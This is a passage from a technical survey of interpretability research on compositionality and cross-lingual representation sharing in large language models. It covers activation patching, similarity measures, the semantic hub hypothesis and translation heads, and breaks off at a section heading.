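The simplest way to combine two meanings is to add their vectors. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how close models come to this with pieces of English words. They used 3,432 words that are single tokens in all six models they studied but can also be split into two tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They combined the vectors of the two pieces and looked for a rotation that maps the combined vectors onto the whole-word vectors, the technique Peng and Søgaard had used to align languages. In all six models, sums matched the vectors of held-out words better than products or absolute differences did.

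The match varied by model. It was close in nearly all layers of Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, but declined in the last layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it was only moderate even for the input vectors and disappeared almost immediately after them, but when the model processed both pieces together, the middle layers matched well. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorisation. A result about composition in one model family may therefore not hold in another, which is a problem for this literature because so much of it uses Llama models.

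Addition also works to some extent for longer texts. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a booking assistant, each labelled with the kinds of information it contains, such as location, theatre name and genre. The vectors for whole sentences correlated with these labels far more strongly than with shuffled ones. But the labels record only what a sentence mentions, so a vector could score well without encoding who did what.

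Adjectives make the limits of addition easy to see. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, because "small" means small for an elephant. An alleged thief may not be a thief at all. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, built tests around three such patterns:

- whether a sentence still holds when its adjective is removed (from "The runner set a new record" to "The runner set a record", but not from "alleged thief" to "thief");
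- whether an adjective carries over to a broader category (from "red car" to "red vehicle", but not from "small elephant" to "small animal");
- whether a compound names a kind of the thing it ends with (a trench coat is a coat, a turncoat isn't).

They gave these tests to twelve models from four families and also examined the models' hidden states. Linear probes on the states predicted the right answers to the first two tests better than chance, usually best in the middle layers. For the compounds, comparing vectors by cosine similarity also gave better results than chance. The models' own answers were erratic. On the test of removing an adjective, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18. On the compounds, scores ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

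Dhar and colleagues conclude that models encode compositional information but do not reliably use it. The prompt scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. On the test with broader categories, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is the score (weighted F1) a model gets by giving the same answer to every question, if the two answers are equally common. Three models also scored the same 78.49 on the adjective-removal test, which would happen if all three always gave the more common answer. These models may have failed to handle the question format, in which case their scores are little evidence of how they combine adjectives with nouns.

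A probe could often succeed by detecting the adjective alone, because "alleged" nearly always blocks the inference and "red" nearly always allows it. Dhar and colleagues note that they did not intervene on the states, so they cannot tell whether the models use what the probes found. They tested only English.

### "The opposite of small"

The best-known example of composition across languages comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku lead from a prompt to an answer. One of the prompts asks for the opposite of "small". Willison (2025) reports in a blog post about the research that the model used similar circuits, meaning similar chains of features, for this prompt in three languages.

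The task has three ingredients: an operation (OPPOSITE), an operand, meaning the thing the operation applies to (SMALL), and an output language. If the model represents them separately, replacing one should change the answer in a predictable way:

| Replaced ingredient | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| None | "large" |
| Operation: synonym instead of opposite | a word like "little" |
| Operand: HOT instead of SMALL | "cold" |
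| Output language: French instead of English | "grand" |

A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that all three kinds of replacement worked, but that in at least one case the experimenters needed about four times the usual activation. Activation that strong may take a model outside its normal range, so the success tells us less about how the model ordinarily computes the answer.

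If the same features for OPPOSITE act on SMALL in three languages, the languages share the operation as well as the concept it acts on, so sharing in this phrase extends beyond individual words. Harrasse and colleagues report something similar for their much smaller models, which used consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. The researchers could change those models' output language by altering a few features in the final layers.

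But "the opposite of small" is a very simple phrase. Its answer is a common word with its own concept, LARGE, and "small" and "large" surely appear together many times in the model's training data. The model could therefore retrieve LARGE without combining OPPOSITE and SMALL into a new concept. A phrase such as "small green kettle" has no one-word equivalent, so the model would have to represent three concepts together. OPPOSITE and SMALL also combine in only one way, whereas DOG, BITE and MAN could mean that the dog bites the man or that the man bites the dog.

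### Word order, language and content

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines longer phrases, though again through translation. It asks whether a model settles the word order of a translation separately from its language and its content. The researchers built three sets of short sentences with translations:

| Data | Items | Languages with one order | Languages with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
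| Adjective and noun | 197 | Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Russian | French, Italian, Vietnamese |
| Verb and object | 154 | Chinese, English, Russian | Japanese, Turkish |
| Modal verb ("has to") and main verb | 31 | Chinese, English, German | Turkish |

Most of the nouns come from the list of picturable words used in the single-word experiments. GPT-4o generated the adjectives and was instructed to avoid any that would form a non-compositional phrase with the noun. The researchers tested three models: Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English; Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model whose language mixture is not public; and mGPT 1.3B, a small model trained on a balanced mixture of languages.

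In the main example, the target prompt calls for "I saw the green car" in French, and the donor prompt calls for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch. One worked translation comes before each request.

```
Target: English: "I saw the green car" - Français: "J'ai vu la
Donor:  English: "I saw the red chair" - Dutch: "Ik zag de
```

French puts the noun next ("voiture verte"), so the target prompt should continue with "voiture". Dutch puts the adjective next ("rode stoel"), so the donor prompt should continue with "rode". The researchers copied activations from one layer of the donor run into the target run and measured the probability of eight possible next words, one for every combination of order, language and content:

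| Next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| voiture ("car") | target's | target's | target's |
| verte ("green") | donor's | target's | target's |
| chaise ("chair") | target's | target's | donor's |
| rouge ("red") | donor's | target's | donor's |
| auto ("car") | target's | donor's | target's |
| groene ("green") | donor's | donor's | target's |
| stoel ("chair") | target's | donor's | donor's |
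| rode ("red") | donor's | donor's | donor's |

In Llama 3 8B, patching the early layers left "voiture" as the most likely word. From layer 14 the most likely word was "verte", so the donor's adjective-first order had carried over, but the answer was still in French and still described the green car. From layer 17 it was "groene", which is Dutch for "green", so the language had changed too but the meaning still came from the target's phrase. From layer 19 it was "rode", the donor's own answer.

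The step where "groene" appears is the most revealing. At layer 17, the copied activations carry over "adjective next" and "in Dutch", but not RED. The model then finds the adjective in the target prompt's English sentence and translates it into Dutch, which the target prompt never mentions. It evidently retrieves GREEN late, after determining that the next word will be a Dutch adjective.

In eight of nine combinations of model and data, the researchers report the same sequence of word order first, then language, then content. The figures below are the largest average increases in probability, with the patched layer in brackets. The columns correspond to "verte", "groene" and "rode" in the example.

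| Data | Model | Donor's order only | Order and language | Order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| | Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| | Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| Verb and object | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| | Aya Expanse | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| | Llama 3 | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
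| Modal and main verb | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| | Aya Expanse | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| | Llama 3 | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

The exception is Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where order and language peak at the same layer. However, "eight of nine" overstates the evidence, because two of the eight are mGPT results in which the increase for order alone rounds to zero, making its peak layer uninformative. The effects in the other six combinations are small, since order alone never raises the average probability by more than 0.10.

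Word order is also hard to isolate in some of the larger models' results. With modal verbs, the effect of order alone in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse was zero unless the donor language was Turkish, which puts the main verb first. When Aya Expanse was given the French and Dutch example, "verte" never became likely, and order and language switched together at layer 15. In a test on 27 more natural sentences, Llama 3 again showed no separate stage for word order.

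The logit lens gives some independent support. When Llama 3 translated "Ich sah den roten Apfel" ("I saw the red apple") from German into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red", but when it translated from French into German, they favoured "red". The English words therefore appeared in the order of the output language, before the model had produced a word in that language. Aya Expanse did the same, while mGPT showed no English in its middle layers. If Llama 3 and Aya Expanse do use an English-like form for word meanings, they don't first compose an English phrase and then rearrange it.

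### A head that carries word order

The researchers also searched for the attention heads responsible. For each head h in the layer where word order switches, and each possible next word t, they computed

R(h, t) = P(t | patch of h) / average of P(t | patch of h′) over all heads h′ in the layer.

A ratio well above 1 means the head favours the word more than a typical head does. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one head stood out for words in the donor's order, with ratios up to about 3 to 5. In mGPT the effect was weaker and spread over several heads, and the strongest head also influenced the language of the answer.

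If such a head carries word order alone, its output should be interchangeable between languages that share an order. To test this, the researchers averaged the head's output over many prompts in one language and put the average into prompts in another. For a translation into French, an average from Vietnamese (also noun-first) should change little, while one from German (adjective-first) should push the model towards the adjective. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

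D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. They compared the balance between noun and adjective before and after the patch.

Averages from languages with a different order changed this balance more, but did not make words in the donor language more likely. The effect was small, as expected from changing a single head. It was clearest in mGPT and Llama 3, but was absent in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse when the target prompt required German.

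This is evidence of interchangeability between languages, the strongest of the three kinds described earlier, though it concerns word order rather than meaning. It also shows why cosine similarity can mislead. The head's average outputs did not cluster by word order, so French and Vietnamese vectors were no more alike than French and German ones. *Separating Syntax from Language* infers that the heads share a function but not a geometry. The vectors might still share a small component for word order that cosine similarity misses.

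### Limits of scoring the next word

The green car experiment tracks only the first word of a two-word phrase, so when the patched model answers "rode", the copied activations could represent RED CHAIR as a unit or just RED. For the same reason, when the model answers "verte", it may have planned a whole phrase in Dutch order or may only be predicting that an adjective comes next.

The design also ties word order to language, since each language in a dataset has only one order. Every donor prompt therefore differs from its target prompt in order. A patch that merely disturbed the model at layer 14 might lower the probability of "voiture" and so raise that of "verte", the other French word in the correct answer. Donor prompts with the same order as the target would have controlled for this, but only the averages for single heads include such a comparison. French could also help separate order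 from language, since it places some adjectives before the noun ("petite voiture"), but the researchers deliberately chose adjectives that follow it.

More important for the question of sharing, the donor and target prompts always have the same source language. In the example, both begin with an English sentence. The researchers varied the source language between sets of prompts, but never put activations from a Japanese sentence into a run on an English one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model reaches the same state from "the red chair" and its Japanese translation.

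Even without these limits, the results would fit all three hypotheses about longer units. Under full sharing, the model could form one representation of GREEN CAR and read the adjective from it. Under word-level sharing, it could combine shared words by rules specific to each language. If content stays spread across the English sentence, the model could retrieve GREEN and CAR from there as it needs them. The late arrival of content fits this last possibility best, but translation may encourage it because the source sentence remains available.

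### Shared grammatical features

Phrases contain grammatical meanings as well as word meanings. "Black dogs" differs from "black dog" by the concept PLURAL. English marks the plural only on the noun, while written French marks it on both the noun and the adjective, as in "chiens noirs". Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied such concepts in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. *Separating Syntax from Language* cites their work as evidence that models often represent grammatical concepts in a form shared between languages.

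Shared grammatical features would extend the evidence for shared representations beyond nouns, the only words tested in the single-word experiments. These features are compatible with the language-specific circuits that Harrasse and colleagues found for determiners, since different circuits can produce the same feature.

But a model can share features across languages without sharing a representation of the whole phrase. "A black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat" contain the same nouns, adjectives and grammatical concepts, so to tell them apart, a model has to bind BLACK to the right animal. It could do this by adding BLACK to its state at "dog", which works in English because the adjective comes first. In French "chien noir", the adjective comes second, so the model can't combine the two concepts until "noir". A shared representation of BLACK DOG would therefore have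 to form at the noun in English and at the adjective in French.

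## Sentences: how similar their representations are across languages

It is even harder to guess where a shared representation would form for a whole sentence. Most researchers avoid the problem by reducing each sentence to a single vector and measuring how close it is to the vector for the sentence's translation.

### From a sentence to one vector

The simplest way to represent a sentence as a single vector is to average the states of all its tokens, as *LinguaMap* (2026) does for prompts in English and other languages. But with causal attention, each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the states near the start reflect little of the sentence, and a plain average gives them as much weight as the rest.

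The last token's state is the only one that can reflect every word. However, the model also uses it to predict what comes next, and that can crowd out the sentence's meaning. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, ran into this with Bible verses, which are so common in training text that models probably memorise many of them. They suspect that the last state then mainly reflects the next memorised word. They get better results overall from a weighted mean of the states h(1) to h(T),

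e = Σ w(t) · h(t), with w(t) = t / (1 + 2 + … + T),

which gives later tokens more weight. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

### Three measures of likeness

Suppose a model gives three English sentences the vectors (10, 2), (10, 0) and (10, −2), and their Japanese translations the vectors (10, 3), (10, 0) and (10, −3). The cosine similarities are:

| | Japanese 1 | Japanese 2 | Japanese 3 |
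|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.883 |
| English 2 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| English 3 | 0.883 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Translations have an average similarity of 0.997, compared with 0.940 for non-matching pairs, a difference of just 0.057. Even non-matching pairs score high because every vector has the same large first number, so they all point in much the same direction.

Retrieval ignores the absolute values and asks whether a sentence's translation beats the distractors, meaning all the other sentences in the set. Writing c(i, j) for the cosine between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other, Kargaran and colleagues compute

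score = (1/n) · Σ [c(i, i) is larger than every other c(i, j) and c(j, i)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. In the table, each value on the diagonal is the largest in its row and column, so the score is 1. With 100 sentences and random similarities, a sentence would pass only once in 199 tries.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) never compares an English vector with a Japanese one directly. For each language, the researcher subtracts the average vector from every sentence's vector and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of sentences. If K is the English table and L the Japanese one, then

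CKA = Σ K(i, j) · L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²),

which is the cosine between the two tables. In the example it is 1, and it drops to 0.25 if the Japanese sentences move along by one place so that every pair is wrong.

CKA measures only how similarly the sentences are arranged in the two languages. If the model rotated every Japanese vector by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 1, but the cosines between translations would all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and retrieval would fail for all three sentences. So a high CKA does not mean that a sentence's vector could replace the vector of its translation.

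### The middle layers

The best-known claim about sentences is the semantic hub hypothesis, which Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024). The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meaning from the senses. In a language model, the hub would be a space in the middle layers where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whether they are in English, Chinese or computer code. Wu and colleagues also propose that the main training language anchors this space, so that the logit lens can partly decode it into that language.

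Wu and colleagues tested four models on 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mainly on English, Baichuan 2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mixture. The models tended to switch back to their main language at the end of a sentence, so the researchers added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent and used the state at the last token. The representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of non-matching sentences, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

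The pattern held for BLOOM too, although the logit lens showed no dominant language in its middle layers. This fits the earlier evidence that sharing doesn't depend on English. For the other models, the logit lens results followed the training data. When given Chinese text, Llama 3 favoured the English translation of the next word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan 2 tended towards Chinese when processing English.

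Retrieval gives similar results for more languages. Kargaran and colleagues used 100 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human-checked translations, and compared each language with English at every layer. Scores were low in the early layers and rose towards the middle. Averaged over 116 languages, the score at each language's best layer was 0.25 for Llama 2 7B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

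Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared tokens in parallel sentences rather than whole-sentence vectors. For each token's state, they found the five nearest states across ten languages. They calculated an index from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully mixed), based on how often these neighbours came from other languages and how many other languages they came from. In most of the multilingual models, the index rose through the middle layers and fell towards the output. It peaked at 0.70 in SmolLM3 3B and 0.63 in Qwen3 8B, but at only 0.15 in OPT 6.7B, whose training text was mainly English.

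*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) disputes that the middle layers are language-independent. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged each sentence's token states. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average vector for their own language than to those for the other two. A classifier could also tell about 200 languages apart at every layer, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.88 and 0.91.

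These results are compatible with a shared representation of content. Each state could have a content part and a separate language part, a possibility that Dumas and colleagues consider for words. Every Spanish sentence could then lie nearest the Spanish average even if its content part were identical to that of its French translation. Martins and Dunn accept that language-independent content could exist alongside the language information, but they rule out, at least for this small model, the possibility that the middle layers discard the language information.

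Holmström and colleagues found some evidence for a separation of this kind. At those layers, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation between states in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models. In the cases they probed, a classifier using only those two directions identified the language no better than chance, while one using all the other directions was right 96–99% of the time.

### Languages with less training text

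Scores for Llama 3.1 8B average 0.65 but vary widely between languages. Kargaran and colleagues plotted 20 languages separately, and those with little text on the web scored lower across the layers. In a two-dimensional map of the model's layer 13, sentences from most of the languages mixed, but those from the lowest-scoring languages formed separate clusters. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the structure of low-resource languages in a model differs more from that of English.

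The writing system also matters. Arabic scored higher in its own script than in Latin script, presumably because the models were trained on far more Arabic in its own script. But among languages with very little text, those in Latin script tended to score higher, which Kargaran and colleagues attribute to tokenisers that suit Latin script.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42 on a second collection, of Bible verses in 101 languages. Some translations use outdated spelling and the verses do not always correspond exactly, so the score does not only measure how poorly the model handles these languages.

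The evidence for fully shared sentence representations is therefore weaker for such languages. The representation of a sentence in one of them may never reach the region where English, French and Chinese converge, however meaning is encoded there.

### Encoders that give translations the same vector

Engineers can also train a model specifically to give translations similar representations. Google's sentence encoder LaBSE learned from pairs of translations to place each sentence closer to its translation than to other sentences. Meta's SONAR also gives a sentence one fixed-size vector, and its decoder can turn that vector back into text in any language it supports. If the decoder correctly rebuilds "the dog bit the man", the vector must contain who bit whom as well as the concepts of dog, biting and man.

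Meta's Large Concept Models use these vectors to write text one sentence at a time. "Concept" in their name means a whole sentence. The model generates the next vector from the SONAR vectors of the sentences so far, and the decoder turns it into text. Meta trained the original only on English. In *Mimir*, Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile (2026) trained a multilingual version with 1.6 billion parameters on about 38.9 billion sentences in 46 languages.

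They did so because they doubted how language-independent SONAR is. For 1,000 pairs of sentences per language, the average cosine between the English sentence's vector and its counterpart's was 0.87 for Greek and French, 0.76 for German, 0.60 for Japanese and 0.49 for Marathi. The low values may partly reflect the data, since the pairs come from WikiMatrix, which a program assembled by searching Wikipedia for likely translations. Musacchio and colleagues also report no baseline for unrelated sentences. Still, it would be wrong to treat SONAR vectors as identical across languages.

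After the main training, Musacchio and colleagues taught Mimir to follow instructions, either in 35 languages or in English alone. The choice made little difference on a question-answering test in several languages, where the multilingual version scored 27.3 and the English-only version 26.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Much of what the model learned from English instructions evidently carried over to other languages, though both versions had already been trained on text in 46 languages. Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 32.8.

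A fixed-size vector can therefore represent a sentence in a largely language-independent way. But LaBSE and SONAR were built to produce such vectors, and an ordinary language model may work without them, so this possibility is not evidence that it packs a sentence into one vector.

### What else raises the score

Real models have the same problem as the toy vectors that all began with 10. Their states lie in a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues found that random pairs of states had average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. A raw cosine of 0.9 between translations may therefore be no higher than the cosine between unrelated sentences.

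Comparing languages by raw cosine is also risky. Across 116 languages, Kargaran and colleagues found that languages whose translations had a high cosine with English mostly had a high cosine for unrelated sentences too (a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B), so much of the difference between languages did not depend on whether the sentences were translations.

Averaging over tokens makes the cone narrower. Suppose every token's state is the sum of a common vector c and an unrelated part whose squared length averages s². For two unrelated texts of T tokens each, the unrelated parts mostly cancel in the mean, and the cosine is about

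|c|² / (|c|² + s²/T).

If the two parts are equally large, this gives 0.83 for five tokens and 0.95 for twenty, so the similarity rises merely because the texts are longer. Tokenisers split some languages into many more tokens than others, so part of a difference between languages may come from the tokeniser. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) criticises earlier work across languages for ignoring this. *LinguaMap*, by contrast, describes the measure as robust even when tokenisation differs substantially.

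Subtracting a baseline or using retrieval removes most of the effect of the cone, but not the effect of shared vocabulary. A sentence and its translation usually mention the same people, places and numbers, while random distractors mostly don't. If only one sentence in a set of 100 is about a volcano, a model could find its translation by recognising just the concept VOLCANO. A model could therefore score well on the hundred-sentence retrieval tests if it shared representations of words across languages but not of how the words combine.

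This objection applies especially to the mean over tokens. A mean of separate word concepts, like the sum of DOG, BITE and MAN, would match across languages without showing who bit whom. A real model's states also reflect context, so their mean could encode who did what to whom. Tests on ordinary translation pairs can't show whether it does, because the distractors rarely include a sentence with the roles reversed.

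Wu and colleagues controlled for shared words, but they compared English with a formal notation rather than another human language. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation labels Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. For 2,233 sentences with two names, they swapped the names in the notation, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. In most of the models, the correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the swapped version was, even after they shuffled the order of the notation's parts. BLOOM did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the last state in some models reflects who did what, but the notation keeps English words and names, so the result doesn't show that the same would hold for Japanese.

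Some measures predict how well models transfer from English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues trained 21 models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. The index of mixed neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the models' performance, against 0.14 for CKA. CKA hardly distinguished the mainly English OPT 6.7B (0.58) from Qwen3 8B (0.63). The index's high correlation does not show that it measures shared meaning, since a model with more multilingual training text would probably do better on both the index and the tasks. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that improving encoders' cosine and retrieval scores does not reliably improve their performance on tasks.

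### Models that never shared any training

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether similar representations require a multilingual model. They used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on text in one language. The models have the same architecture but different vocabularies, parameter values and training text. The main experiments used models with 125 million parameters each and covered nine languages, giving 36 language pairs. The non-English training text contained at most 0.1% English.

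Zhou and colleagues ran parallel sentences through each pair of models and computed CKA. As a control, they paired each sentence with one that was not its translation. On FLORES-200, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for the control, using the position-weighted mean at the last layer. Similar languages scored higher (0.82 for English and German, 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), and syntactic distance was the best predictor. CKA also rose with the amount of training text, but English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic still scored well above the control.

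The result also held for models other than Goldfish. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, covering English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average similarity was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for the control.

They next looked for a rotation that would map one model's vectors onto another's, as Peng and Søgaard did for words inside one model. They fitted it on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest vector was the translation in 0.2% of cases before rotation and 88.7% after. A less constrained linear map and a small neural network reached only about 81%. For English and French, retrieval was best in the middle of the network, reaching 98.1% in layer 8. So even the advantage of the middle layers can appear without joint training.

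#### Patching a country from one model into another

Similarly arranged representations might still be useless to another model, so Zhou and colleagues tried activation patching. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saved the state at the last token of the country's name. They then rotated that state and inserted it into another model, such as the German one, at the name of a different country, from a chosen layer to the last. They used the rotation they had fitted on whole sentences, without adjusting it for countries.

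A patch counted as a success if it made the donor country's capital more likely in the language of the receiving model. For each target language they tested 870 combinations of countries:

| State put into the receiving model | Successes across five target languages |
|---|---|
| Its own state for the donor country | 76–98% |
| The English model's state, rotated | 66–85% |
| A random state with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
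| The English model's state, not rotated | below 50% |

The target languages were French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. German did best, with 85% for the rotated state compared with 98% for the German model's own state. Between English and German, the same rotations also did better than the random states on six other kinds of fact, though the samples for three of these were too small to be sure.

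The measure is lenient. Zhou and colleagues count a patch as a success if it makes the donor's answer more likely, even if that answer does not become the most likely one, though they write that the patch "flips" the prediction. They also scored only the first token of the answer and chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language.

The controls have another problem. Replacing the state at "Spain" in the receiving prompt removes the reason to answer "Madrid", which could make every other capital more likely, including Paris. The random states don't rule this out because they weren't rotated into the receiving model's space. A rotated state for a third country would have been a better control. If the rotated state for Italy made "Paris" more likely as often as the one for France did, the patch would be carrying over little more than the idea of some other country.

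*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, an abstract about the same family of models, reports that patching works without a learned map. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, unrotated states did worse than chance. The second result is easier to believe, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions for the same concepts.

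#### Why this weakens the argument from similarity

Two models with no parameters in common arrange sentences similarly, even though they cannot share a representation in the sense meant here. A multilingual model could in principle contain English and Japanese systems that are just as separate. CKA between the two languages would still be high, and so would retrieval accuracy after a rotation, because the texts describe the same world and human languages have features in common.

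Retrieval without a rotation is stronger evidence of shared representations. It almost never succeeded between separate Goldfish models, but Llama 3.1 8B reached an average of 0.65. So within one multilingual model, many languages share some directions for the same content. That content might be only a few topic words, and a measure of distance cannot show whether later layers could use the Japanese state in place of the English one. Testing this requires swapping the states within one model and checking its output.

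## Sentences: what happens when states are exchanged between languages

Swapping states is harder to do with sentences than with words. When Dumas and colleagues put one word's state in place of another's, the answer was a single word, and its first token was usually enough to identify it. The translation of a sentence runs to many tokens, and its probability is the product

P(y₁ … yₙ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

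where every factor also depends on the prompt. A patch at the end of the prompt acts most directly on the first factor. For the later ones, the model can also use the words it has already written and the source sentence, which it can still read through attention.

Suppose a model is prompted to give "the cat ate the fish" in French, and an experimenter overwrites the prompt's last state with one from a run on the Japanese for "the dog bit the man". If the new state holds the whole event, the model should write "le chien a mordu l'homme" ("the dog bit the man"). If it holds only the start of the answer, the model might take the rest from its own prompt and write "le chien a mangé le poisson" ("the dog ate the fish"). If it holds nothing about either sentence, the model should still write "le chat a mangé le poisson" ("the cat ate the fish"). All three answers begin with "le", so the experimenter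 can't distinguish them by the first token.

### Heads that carry the instruction to translate

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, split translation into two jobs, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning, and looked for the attention heads behind each. Their prompts give five sentences with translations and then a sixth sentence to translate. There is no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. They spoiled these examples in two ways:

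- They replaced the translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages, so that the examples no longer showed which language to write in.
- They replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language, so that the examples no longer showed that the answer should mean the same as the source.

If a head carries the missing information, copying its output from intact prompts into a spoiled one should make the correct next token more likely. For a sentence, the experimenter has to decide which token to test. Lasnier and colleagues fed the model the reference translation under both prompts and chose the position where its predictions differed most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

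i* = the i that maximises D(P(· | intact prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ P(· | spoiled prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)).

The choice mattered less than one might expect. In Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, using the first token of the answer gave the same top two heads for language. In the 12B version, steering worked about equally well with every choice tested, though smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

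In Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions (English into and out of ten languages). Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads for the two jobs by taking the top 5% for each and computing the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.13, which means the sets shared about 23% of their heads, compared with 5% for sets drawn at random. The two jobs therefore rely mostly, but not entirely, on different heads.

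Next they tested whether these heads are enough to make the model translate. They averaged each head's output over many intact prompts, then added the averages to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt containing only a sentence, without examples or instructions. Steering with 1% of the heads for each job gave Gemma 3 12B an average BLEU score of 34.9. Prompting it with five worked examples gave 37.5. BLEU measures, out of 100, how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation.

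Steering with only one set of heads usually failed, but the two sets' roles are less distinct than the names "language heads" and "translation heads" suggest. The paper gives an example with five English sentences to be translated into French. With the translation heads alone, the model translated two into Chinese, one into Spanish and two into French. With the language heads alone, it answered two with "Vrai" ("True") but translated the other three into good French. Apparently, steering the model towards French is sometimes enough to make it translate an English sentence.

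Lasnier and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero while giving the model an explicit instruction. Without 1% of the language heads, Gemma could no longer stay in the target language and wrote mixtures such as "émissions de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP". Without the translation heads, it tended to repeat the source or lose part of its meaning. Removing language heads did much less damage to translation into English, presumably because the model writes in English by default.

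#### Using vectors from another pair of languages

The most relevant test of sharing was to combine language vectors from one translation direction with translation vectors from another. Translation quality stayed about the same, except when the vectors came from directions into Wolof, which the model writes poorly. The top translation head's outputs had cosines of 0.7–0.9 between most directions, and about 0.9 between directions that shared a source or target language. Their cosine with the head's average output on ordinary web text was near 0, so the high values are not just due to hidden states occupying a narrow cone. Cosines were about 0.3 lower for directions involving Wolof. The top language head's outputs were similar mostly when the target language was the same.

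This is good evidence that a model uses much the same signal for "write something that means the same" in many languages. But the signal does not contain the meaning of any particular sentence. Lasnier and colleagues compute the vectors in advance by averaging over other sentences, and add the same ones whatever the model has to translate, so the model must get the meaning from the source sentence in its prompt. As with "the opposite of small", the experiment shows a shared operation but gives little evidence about the form of what the operation acts on, so it fits all three hypotheses about longer units.

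*Paths Not Taken* (2025) relies on the same property of averages in its work on factual questions. Its "recall vector" is the mean of last-token states over prompts about many relations in many languages. The vector is meant to be a general signal to recall a fact, and it could not contain any particular fact.

### Four donors for one sentence

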